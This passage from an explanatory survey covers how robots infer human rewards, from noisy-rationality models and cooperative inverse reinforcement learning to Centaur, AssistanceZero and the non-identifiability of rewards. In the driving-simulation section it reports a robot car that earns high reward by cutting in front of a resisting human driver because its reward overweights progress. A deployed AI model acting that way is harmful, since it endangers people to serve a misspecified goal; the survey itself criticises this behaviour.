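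If a person fetches coffee one day and takes tea the next, a robot that reasons this way ends up 81 per cent confident that they love coffee, because it doesn't just count choices.

The robot gets all this from its assumption about how people choose. If the person fetched coffee because they hadn't noticed the tea, the 94 per cent is unwarranted. A wrong β would also distort the answer, sometimes badly.

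### Why an exponential?

Psychologists and economists used this formula long before roboticists did, but that doesn't justify it. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive it starting from satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited minds pick something good enough instead of searching for the best.

They represent a satisficing person as someone whose average reward falls short of the best available by an amount ε. Many patterns of choice have that average, so they apply the principle of maximum entropy again. Let p be the probability of an option and r its reward. The task is to maximise −Σ p log p, on condition that Σ p × r equals the best reward minus ε and that the probabilities add up to 1. Attach a multiplier β to the first condition and λ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each p to zero:

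−log p − 1 + β r + λ = 0, and therefore p ∝ exp(β r).

The multiplier β turns out to be the rationality coefficient, and a larger shortfall ε means a smaller β.

Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that satisficing and noisy rationality are equivalent holds for their version of satisficing, which differs substantially from Simon's. Their derivation replaces a threshold that each choice must meet with an average that the choices must reach together. Under Simon's version, someone who accepts any drink worth at least 0 would never choose one worth −1, and wouldn't care whether a drink was worth 1 or 2. The noisily rational tea lover chooses the drink worth −1 about one time in twenty, and does care about the difference between 1 and 2.

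It also assumes that the modeller knows nothing else about how the person chooses. Maximum entropy is a rule for what to believe when the average is the only information. Gleave and Toyer mention one defence of the rule, that it minimises a forecaster's expected loss if an adversary picks the truth from everything consistent with the data. That is a decent reason for a robot to forecast cautiously, but it isn't evidence that people's mistakes follow an exponential curve. If the modeller knows that people reach for the nearest thing out of habit, the robot ought to use a different distribution.

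The derivation also gives no reason to assume that everyone has the same β, as the tea-and-coffee robot did, rather than that everyone satisfices to the same degree. With β = 1, tea lovers fall short of the best reward they could get by 0.14 on average, and coffee lovers by 0.27. If both types fell short by 0.14, coffee lovers would need a β of about 1.8. After seeing someone take tea, the robot would then put the probability that they are a tea lover at 87 per cent, not 78.

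A more practical argument for the formula is that it gives every option some probability, so a single slip can never make the robot rule out the true reward function, the way the third trip across the kitchen did.

### Pushes, words and the off switch

Robots can learn from many kinds of human behaviour, and Jeon and colleagues argue that most of them are implicitly choices, which they call reward-rational choices. To interpret one, a robot needs the set of options the person was choosing from, and a way to translate each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can score. They call this translation "grounding".

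| What the person does | Options the person is assumed to have had | What the robot scores |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two robot motions | Those two motions | The motions themselves |
| Demonstrates a task | Every motion they could have demonstrated | The motions themselves |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The original motion, smoothly bent by each push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Standing still from then on, or carrying on |
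| Says "avoid the rug" | Other instructions they could have given | Motions that fit each instruction |

A robot can learn a lot about what a person wants from a single press of its off switch. Suppose it considers its current motion equally likely to be worth 2 more or 2 less than standing still. With β = 1, if the person switches it off, the probability that the motion is worth 2 less rises to 88 per cent. The robot can then avoid the same motion in future.

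A robot can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, if each depends only on the reward and not on the others. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations most informative when the robot knew little, and comparisons more useful later for fine-tuning. They add that the kind of feedback a person chooses is evidence too. Someone who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the robot's arm presumably thinks a nudge would not have been enough.

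The weak point is that the robot usually has to guess which options the person was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues admit that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. If the robot assumes its owner could have switched it off at any moment, it will count an hour without interruption as approval, even if the owner was out in the garden.

### When the person knows the robot is learning

So far the person has had no reason to behave differently when a robot is watching, but in real life people often do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher also shows the learner where the spare coffee is and what happens if the pot stays on the heat too long. They also point out that a robot shouldn't adopt the reward it infers as its own. If it learns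 that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it should bring the owner coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

Their model is a game in which both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ is the reward's parameters. The person knows θ from the start. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over θ and must learn more from what the person does. Because they share this reward, the robot benefits from learning θ, and the person benefits from teaching it to the robot.

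"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves by example that expert demonstrations are not always best in a game where a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. In the example, the person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ could be anything below 0.5, takes the average, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one paperclip and one staple, worth 1.00, the robot infers that they like the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

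The same arithmetic gives the range of θ in which teaching gives a higher reward. If the person makes two staples, the total is 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). If the person makes one of each, the total is 51 of each, worth 51. A person who prefers staples should therefore make one of each when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45, and by symmetry a person who prefers paperclips should do so when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.55.

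Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. The expert headed straight for the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The teacher also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robots that had watched the teacher did better on every measure. The robots learned best when they assumed the person's choices were somewhat noisy. If a robot assumes the person acts perfectly, many different reward functions predict exactly the same path, so the robot can't tell them apart.

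No human took part in this, and the theory requires a lot of both players. To use the best pair of policies, the person and the robot would have to agree on them in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. In the version of the game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person has to keep track of what the robot currently believes, because their best action depends on it. What the robot should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole policy. One paperclip and one staple mean "exactly equal" if the person is a plain expert and "roughly equal" if they are teaching. A robot that mistakes an ordinary demonstration for a lesson, or the reverse, will draw the wrong conclusion.

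Later work has made the game easier to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the computation by an exponential factor and drops the requirement that the human be rational. The simulated humans still ended up teaching the robot. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms by which the human and the assistant can each learn a near-optimal policy over repeated rounds, which removes some of the need for them to agree in advance.

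Of the models here, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning comes closest to treating the person as a full agent. An earlier model of assistance treated the person as part of the robot's environment. In the cooperative model, the person influences what the robot believes for their own purposes, as people do when they show a guest where the cups are. But the model represents those purposes as a fixed reward parameter θ, which the person knows completely before the game begins.

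### When the person is still finding out

People often don't know what they like until they have tried it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a standard problem in which a player chooses among several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. In each round, the person asks for an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or a different one. Only the person then sees the reward, so the robot has to learn from the requests alone.

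If a person knows what they like and only slips now and then, the robot can help by pulling whichever arm they have asked for most often. The slips tend to average out, so the robot can expect to make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the game goes on. The same policy can fail completely with a person who is still learning what they like. Suppose someone tries coffee for the first time, gets a bad cup, and asks for tea from then on. The robot always serves tea because that is the usual request. The person never gets a second cup of coffee, which they might have loved, and each further request for tea makes the robot more confident that they prefer tea.

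A robot that knows the person is learning can do better. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person most often asks for whatever has been best so far, the robot can lead the pair to the best arm in the long run. To do this, it has to keep trying every arm, but less and less often over time, and otherwise follow the person's most frequent request. When they let the robot choose between acting and deferring to the person, it usually learned to try arms first for the person's benefit, then watch what the person asked for, and then act on what it had seen.

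In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, the robot either had the right model of the person or assumed that the person was noisily optimal and so already knew what they liked. One simulated person chose the best arm so far nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. The robot with the right model increased that person's total reward by 2.1, and the robot that assumed noisy optimality reduced it by almost 4. For all but one of the simulated strategies, assuming noisy optimality was worse than giving no help.

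A person who learns badly alone can be easier for a robot to help than one who learns well. Someone who sticks with an arm after a win and switches at random after a loss does badly alone, because they keep abandoning good arms. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last round was a win or a loss. With the robot's help, this person fell 3.5 points short of always choosing the best arm, close to the 3.2-point shortfall of the best unassisted strategy.

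All of these people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues say that research on how real people learn should come next. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the model to household robots and people who avoid risk, but made the robot's task easier by letting it see the rewards.

### In robotics today

Inverse reinforcement learning is now textbook material. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) covers it alongside behaviour cloning, which copies a policy directly, and warns that several reward functions may fit the same demonstrations. In much of the newer research on robots that work near people, a person watches the robot and steps in when something goes wrong, rather than giving a full demonstration. The robot uses the correction as evidence about the person's reward.

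A single correction can be ambiguous. If someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the push also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) instead let the person move the laptop in a virtual scene while the robot repeats the same motion. Since nothing else has changed, the person must care about the laptop.

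In one test, a cup that the robot could safely ignore stood next to the laptop. Correcting the robot's motion couldn't teach any of the models that only the laptop mattered, but moving the laptop taught one of them. The researchers produced all the corrections themselves, so they don't yet know whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people and looked at when people stepped in as well as what they did. The person presumably considers the corrected motion better than what the robot was about to do. Assuming this is weaker than treating the correction as an expert demonstration, because the corrected motion need not be the best possible one. The seconds before the correction are also informative, since the person presumably liked what they saw less and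 less. Wang and Fitzgerald tried two versions of that idea, one in which the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse and one in which it improves to a peak and then declines.

Nobody can observe what these people really valued, so the researchers instead tested how well the learned values could be used to infer a person's goal and predict their corrections. Comparing the corrected motion with the planned one worked particularly well for inferring goals. The moments before the correction were a strong predictor of when people would step in. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

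## Does a reward model beat learning people's behaviour directly?

A merging car can predict a driver's reaction with a theory-of-mind model, which starts from what the driver wants. It can also use a black-box model, usually a neural network trained on recordings of how drivers react.

Swamy and colleagues point out that comparing the two approaches on real roads would be very expensive and would mean letting robots fail around people. They compared them in simulation instead, where they could also control exactly how wrong the robot's theory of mind was.

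### A merge the robot has to discover

The robot car drives in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Trucks occupy the middle and right lanes ahead, and a human driver is approaching from behind in the middle or left lane. The robot gets the most reward by moving into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. If it waits for the human to pass, it stays safe but loses a lot of progress.

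The "human" was a program. At each step it looked five steps ahead, took the robot's plan as known, and chose whatever gave it the highest total reward. The theory-of-mind robot assumed exactly this, down to the features in the reward, so it only had to find the weights. Swamy and colleagues compared three approaches:

- The theory-of-mind robot estimated the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, then planned around the driver's predicted best response.
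- The black-box robot used a neural network that took in the recent movements of both cars and the robot's own plan, and output the driver's next moves. It then planned in the same way.
- The model-free robot had no model of the driver. It tried things and shifted towards whatever had earned more reward.

A black-box model depends heavily on which situations its data contain, so Swamy and colleagues trained theirs in three ways. One version learned from recordings of the human near a car that kept a constant speed, the same recordings the theory-of-mind robot used. Another alternated between driving and retraining, and so learned from its own encounters. The last also learned from recordings of a robot that already drove optimally around this particular human, which they call idealised exploration and admit is a kind of cheating.

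The theory-of-mind and black-box robots both first learned from recordings of the human driving alone, which contained no reactions to other cars. The theory-of-mind robot still merged in front of the human from the start. Its reward model already had a feature for distance from other cars, so it predicted that the human would slow down if the robot moved over. The black-box network's predictions hardly changed from one robot plan to another, because the human's driving in its training data had never depended on a robot.

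The theory-of-mind robot then improved with more recordings, but the black-box robot that learned from the same recordings never found the merge. More surprisingly, neither did the black-box robot that learned from its own driving. It didn't predict that the human would yield, so it never moved over, and its training data never showed the human yielding. With idealised exploration, the black-box robot reached about the same reward as the theory-of-mind robot, but it needed roughly ten times as much data, and on average it still let the human pass before merging. The model-free robot used several orders of magnitude more data than the others and still performed far worse.

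The reward model gives the tenfold saving when its assumptions are perfectly true, which they never are with people. Part of the saving also came from a collision feature that engineers had put into the model before the robot saw any data. Swamy and colleagues concede that the theory-of-mind robot might also have got stuck behind the human if it had started from different weights and its recordings had contained no interaction between the cars.

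### Eight drivers the robot got wrong

The researchers changed the simulated driver in eight ways, without changing the robot's theory of mind, to see how quickly the advantage disappeared.

| Altered driver | What the robot's model leaves out |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | The driver can't see cars in the blind spots |
| Lane prediction | The driver swerves away as soon as the robot angles slightly towards the lane |
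| Myopic | The driver plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Non-isotropic distance | The driver minds a car in the same lane more than one alongside |
| Bounded controls | The driver can turn and accelerate only half as hard |
| Blind-spot protective | The driver dislikes having a car in the blind spot |
| Panicking | The driver is slow, and stops dead if another car is less than two lengths behind |
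| Aggressive | The driver wants to stay in front of the robot |

The theory-of-mind robot did better at first with all of these drivers. With enough data, the black-box robot matched it in most cases but never surpassed it.

One reason is that several of the changes make the driver slower, which leaves more room to merge, so any robot that attempts the merge will succeed. Another is that a roughly right assumption, such as that drivers avoid collisions, is better than none when data are scarce.

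The aggressive driver is the odd case, because the theory-of-mind robot's wrong prediction earned it a higher reward than better predictions would have. The robot expected this driver to slow down much more than they did, which compensated for planning only a short way ahead. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a robot merging in front of the aggressive driver loses 6 points in the struggle for the gap and then gains 1 point per step. Over a five-step plan the total is −1, so a robot with accurate predictions doesn't merge, even though the total over twenty steps would be 14. A robot that wrongly expects to lose only 3 points in the struggle calculates a total of 2 over five steps, and merges.

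The errors can't be relied on to cancel out. Swamy and colleagues say that in another environment they could just as well add up, and they expect black-box models to do better on average once they have enough data of the right kind. The robot's behaviour also doesn't seem like good driving. It forced its way in front of someone who was trying to keep it out, and it scored well because the reward function the researchers had written for it gave so much weight to progress.

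Swamy and colleagues also trained models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones without retraining. The theory-of-mind model generally lost less performance. But nearly all the altered drivers still maximise some reward, with different features, limits or foresight. A driver who follows habits or copies the car in front would be a harder test. The study had no human participants, and it covered one task and one version of the theory of mind. Swamy and colleagues say it doesn't settle which kind of model to use. It does show that a robot with a black-box model can be so cautious that it never sees a particular human reaction, and so never learns it.

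### Copying people in a kitchen game

The best-known evidence for learning people's behaviour directly comes from a study with real people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, dish it up and serve it for 20 points. The five kitchens are deliberately awkward. In one, the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another neither can make a soup alone.

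AI systems had beaten experts at games such as Go after self-play, which means practising against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues argue that this works for opponents, whose mistakes help the agent. They argue that it fails for partners because a partner's mistakes hurt both players, and hurt most when the agent hasn't allowed for them. In one of their small examples, an agent facing an opponent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In another, an agent expects its partner to pick the best option, which would give them both 8, but the partner blunders and they both get 1.

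To make an agent that did allow for them, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to train a network that copies what people do, without assuming why they do it. Then they trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this imitation person as its partner. They trained a second imitation person on the other half, to serve as an unfamiliar partner in simulated tests. The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the second imitation person. The agent trained with the first imitation person did much better with the second.

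Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one of three agents. The first agent had practised by self-play, the second within a small population of agents, and the third with the imitation person. Teams with the third agent scored higher than both other groups in three kitchens and about the same as the better group in the remaining two. Overall, the third agent did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01).

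These figures leave out 41 games in which people made no effort to cooperate and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to test its limits. With those games included, the advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant, but the advantage over plain self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Since real users also test a robot's limits, the weaker result may be more relevant.

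The model that imitated people was crude. It sometimes got stuck walking into things, so the researchers added a rule that made it take a random step when this happened. It still predicted real people far better than the self-play agents did. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for its partner to bring soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other.

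The study compared learned behaviour with a much weaker model than noisy rationality, so its result does not show that reward models are worse in general. A self-play agent in effect assumes that its partner maximises the shared reward perfectly and has picked up the same arbitrary habits. The reward was right, since everyone in the game did want to serve soup, but the human model was wrong about how people would act on that goal, such as how they would carry onions. No agent in the study used a noisily rational model of the person, and Carroll and colleagues suggest a theory of mind as one way to make their imitation-based models of people more reliable in unfamiliar situations.

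Their imitation model of a person also did not learn during the game, whereas real players learned to anticipate the agent's habits and step out of its way. A reward function would not have fixed this.

### Models trained on millions of choices

A few dozen recorded games are not much data for learning how people behave. The best-known attempt to do this at scale is Centaur, a large language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues trained further on a collection of psychology experiments called Psych-101 (*Centaur*, 2024). The collection contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. Nature published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

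Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants and had Centaur predict each of their choices from the choices before it. They compared it with specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. Some of these closely resemble the reward models in robotics, because they assume that a person learns how much reward each option gives and then chooses by the noisy-rationality formula. Centaur predicted better in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models. This means that Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64 per cent, and the specialised models about 57 per cent.

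It also did better in some experiments it hadn't trained on. Its training data included games with two slot machines, and in a similar game with three it scored 0.42 against the specialised model's 0.98 (lower is better). This is roughly the transfer to new situations that people usually cite as the advantage of rewards.

So in the laboratory, a black-box model with enough data seems to predict people better than models that represent them as having values. It is less clear whether a robot could use such a model. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting someone's next choice from producing a whole run of choices unaided. Suppose one slot machine pays 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds they swap. A rule that predicts a sensible player will repeat their last choice will be right on nearly every round,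 but it will never switch machines if it is used to play the game alone. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play alone, some runs never switched either, although it had predicted simulated players well one round at a time.

A robot that plans several steps ahead is in the harder of these two positions, because it has to predict the person's action, its own reply and the person's next action without a real person to correct the simulation along the way. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur behaved like people when it played alone in a task about exploring unfamiliar options. Namazova and colleagues tried the same task and found that, unlike people, Centaur didn't explore more when more rounds remained. The teams used different measures, so their disagreement is partly about what counts as playing like a person.

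Critics have also asked whether Centaur responds to the tasks at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with an instruction to answer "J" every time. Centaur did not follow the instruction and still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. Even when they deleted everything except the list of past choices, Centaur beat the specialised models in two of the four experiments. They suspect that it relies on statistical patterns in the sequence of answers.

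A larger test went against the strongest version of this criticism. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 per cent of their gain over guessing. When the researchers also replaced the details of what participants saw and the results they got with vague placeholders, the models did worse than guessing, so they had evidently been using the details of the task.

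For robotics, the 84 per cent may be the more interesting number, because it suggests how well models can predict people without an explicit statement of what those people are trying to do. The experimenter's instructions tell participants what to aim for, and the models predicted people fairly well without them. The models may still have had information about the aim, because the results that participants saw, such as points won, often reveal it.

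Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on new participants in familiar experiments. But in 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of their fourteen models beat the best ordinary language model that had not trained on human choices. This limit matters for household robots because they will face many unfamiliar situations.

If a reward function describes something stable about a person, it should let a robot predict that person's behaviour in one task from their behaviour in another. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) tests whether a model can make such predictions. Extra training greatly improved them, but shuffling the evidence from the first task made them only slightly worse (in one group of tasks, the score went from 0.774 to 0.798, where lower is better). Most of the improvement seems to come from knowing how people in general behave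 in such tasks.

This doesn't make Centaur an account of agency. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a model of behaviour without cognition. It commits to no mechanism, so it could learn equally well from invented data in which people remember long lists better than short ones. Oh and Gobet agree that such models don't explain how people choose, but recommend using them as a benchmark, because a good black-box predictor shows how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and so how much a theory has missed. The same comparison would be a useful check on a robot's reward model. If a network trained on the same observations predicts the person much better than the reward model does, the reward model is missing some regularity in the person's behaviour.

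The imitation looks weaker when people choose their own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested several language models, including Centaur, on a task in which the learner decides what to practise, and found that they chose differently from people.

### Imitation with a goal built in

A robot can also combine the two kinds of model. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds with a mixture of the two in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that only they can see, and an assistant tries to help. The two share a reward, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They gain 1 point for each block that brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose 1 for each that takes it further away. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas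 those in earlier studies of this kind had about ten or fewer.

To train an assistant, the researchers built eight models of the person. Two were pure reward maximisers that had learned on their own to build quickly, one with some randomness added to approximate noisy rationality. Three copied human builders, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. One learned from the sessions where the person built alone, one from those where the person had help, and one from both. The other three were hybrids, each using a different copying model. A hybrid searches ahead for moves that earn reward, as a chess program does, but concentrates on moves that its copying model rates as likely for a human.

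| Model of the person | Error in predicting real people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser with randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Best copying model | 1.89 | 41% |
| Hybrid based on it | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The errors are cross-entropies, so lower is better. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual, the best copying model typically assigned a probability of about 15 per cent to a person's actual next move, and the maximiser with search about 0.1 per cent. The maximisers were far better at building than real people. The copying model predicted single moves best, but when it built alone, its small errors accumulated and it fell well behind real people, much as Centaur did when it played alone. The hybrid was slightly less accurate on single moves but built at nearly a human pace.

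Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with pure reward maximisers did worst, and those trained with hybrids did best. The researchers blame the assumption that people are rational or noisily rational. That is probably right, and it fits earlier results, including Laidlaw and Dragan's work on the Boltzmann policy distribution. But the comparison was uneven, because the copying models learned entirely from the recordings, which the maximisers didn't use at all. A fairer comparison would have included a reward model with its rationality coefficient fitted to the same 18 sessions.

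Cornelisse and Vinitsky, whom Laidlaw and colleagues cite, tried a similar mixture for traffic in 2024. They trained simulated drivers by self-play and used human driving data to keep them human-like. Broaddus and colleagues instead fitted a linear response rule to drivers, which is purely learned but covers a much narrower situation.

Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest that a language model could play the human in training if prompted to act like a person with a particular task. The chat assistants that people already use may be a poor choice for this role. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces a successor to Psych-101 with 26 million responses from 208,021 people. It finds that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, makes the model's behaviour less like that of the people in the experiments. A robot that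 practised with such a partner might be unprepared for how real people behave, as the self-play cooks were.

### Predicting a person and helping one

The same Minecraft study includes the clearest test of whether an assistant needs only to predict people well. Laidlaw and colleagues used the best copying model to generate 10,000 building sessions, deleted the blueprints from the records, and trained a network to predict the builder's next move from the rest. As an assistant, this network made a move whenever it predicted with high confidence that the builder was about to make it. The researchers compared this network with their own system, AssistanceZero, which estimates from the builder's actions which block belongs in each place, predicts what the builder will do next, and uses both to plan its own moves.

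In simulation, a builder needed 245 actions alone, 240 with help from the network that predicted moves, and 179 with help from AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house itself. Further training on recordings of a human expert assistant hardly improved the predicting network.

AssistanceZero differs from the predicting network in several ways, so its advantage may not come entirely from estimating the goal. But another comparison supports the value of that estimate. The researchers also trained assistants on the shared reward with a standard reinforcement learning method that has no separate step for estimating the goal, and most of these assistants built almost nothing. They had learned mainly that placing a block without information about the intended house is usually a mistake.

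Sixteen people then built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with the network trained on the expert's recordings, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the network 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The way it responded to corrections impressed them. If it had built a wall too high and the person removed one block of the top row, it would remove others.

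In this system, the recordings showed how people build, which the pure reward maximisers had got badly wrong. The reward defined what counted as a finished house, so the assistant could place missing blocks that the person was not about to place next. However, the experimenters had given each person a blueprint, so there was a definite goal to find, whereas someone designing their own house may not have one yet.

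A black-box model can predict a person's behaviour almost perfectly and still be no use to a robot that is meant to help them. Suppose someone keeps trying and failing to twist the lid off a jar. After enough observations, the model correctly predicts another failed twist. A robot that carried out the predicted action for them would also fail to open the jar. To help, the robot has to infer that the person wants the jar open, even though it has never seen them open it.

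A reward model can at least represent that goal, but it can still infer the wrong one. If its model of the person assumes that people succeed at what they attempt, the reward that best fits the evidence is one for twisting lids, and the robot will tighten the jar so that the person can keep twisting.

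## If every behaviour fits some reward, does the model say anything?

A person struggling with a jar lid fits both a reward for opening jars and a reward for twisting lids. A blunter objection is that if some reward function fits anything a person might do, then the claim that people maximise reward functions rules out no behaviour and applies equally to anything else that moves.

The mathematics behind the objection is simple and correct. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as the trips across the kitchen showed. A defender might ask for a reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives, but that is no harder to arrange. Take any policy π that picks a definite action in each state, and let

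R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

Someone who follows the policy π earns one point per step, or T points over T steps, and anyone who departs from π even once earns at most T − 1. So π is the only optimal policy, apart from variants that differ from it only in states nobody reaches. The same argument works for any policy, so someone who walks into the same wall all day is behaving optimally under a reward for walking into that wall.

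A model that allows for inconsistent choices can still fit any behaviour. If a person picks each option with probability P, assigning that option a utility of log(P)/β makes the formula for noisy rationality return exactly P. A drawing pin that lands point up 73 per cent of the time then counts as a noisily rational agent that prefers landing point up. Utility functions, which score whole courses of events, are even less restrictive. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. This person may prefer apples, but a utility function that assigns one to that exact sequence of purchases and zero to every other fits just as well.

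So the fact that some reward fits a person's behaviour is no evidence that the person is an agent. But the modeller has to know the behaviour before writing these trick rewards. A reward for walking into one particular wall can't predict what the person will do in a room without that wall. It would be much more impressive if a reward function written last week predicted what someone does this week in an unfamiliar room.

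### Wants and ways of planning

A robot that has to help people faces a harder version of the problem, because it may predict their behaviour perfectly and still not know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the policy and has to infer both parts from it.

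Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. They also assume the robot already knows how the person would act in every state, so it has nothing more to learn by watching.

A planner that ignores rewards is hardly a believable account of anyone, but the problem also arises with more ordinary ones. Take the coffee lover from the earlier example, who values coffee at 2, tea at 0 and the walk to the coffee at −1, and so fetches coffee 73 per cent of the time when β = 1. Now reverse every sign, including that of β. This second person values coffee at −2 and enjoys the walk at +1, so fetching coffee is worth −1, and with β = −1 they tend to choose whatever is worse for them. The formula depends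 only on the product of β and utility, which has not changed:

exp(−1 × −1) / (exp(−1 × −1) + exp(−1 × 0)) = e / (e + 1), or about 73 per cent.

The two descriptions also make the same predictions in every other kitchen. For example, both give 27 per cent if the walk is three times as long. But they call for opposite kinds of help. A robot that accepted the first would bring coffee, while one that accepted the second would pour the coffee away and put the tea at the far end of the room.

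Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever a robot does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the robot's choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Nobody thinks coffee drinkers secretly hate coffee, but their behaviour doesn't rule it out, so we need some other reason to ignore the possibility.

### Would a preference for simplicity settle it?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring the simplest theory, as scientists usually do when several fit the same data, would not help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing.

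Their argument has two steps. First, any pair of planner and reward that fits a person must contain enough information to produce the person's whole policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Second, a program for the policy can be turned into a trick pair with a few extra lines. The reward can be zero everywhere, with a planner that follows the policy regardless, or it can be 1 for the action the person takes, with a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The trick pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits the person can be.

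In the second step, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair we would call reasonable is more complicated, because it must specify which parts of behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to account for that difference. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. They conclude that the reasonable pair must contain a lot of information that the policy does not.

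This second step is the weak one, and they present its conclusion as a conjecture, supported by arguments they call mostly qualitative. They would have to show that the reasonable pair is more complicated than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. Showing that the pair is complicated is not enough, because people's behaviour is complicated too. If people do act by planning towards goals, that program might contain the goals and the planning, and the trick pairs would then be slightly longer because they are built on top of it. The same two-step argument would cast doubt on physics. One could describe the history of the universe with no laws and an "initial condition" that lists everything that ever happens, but few physicists would conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

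Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the reasonable pair could have the shortest program in an odd enough language. They restrict their result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. This seems fair, although there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

These objections don't affect the reversal of signs, because it doesn't rely on the second step. It adds two minus signs to whichever pair we start with, so the coffee lover and the backwards coffee hater are about equally simple however people really work. Armstrong contrasts this with physics in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. An engineer can use either of two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions, but two rewards that make the same predictions about a person can still lead a robot to do opposite things.

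### Learning people's errors along with their wants

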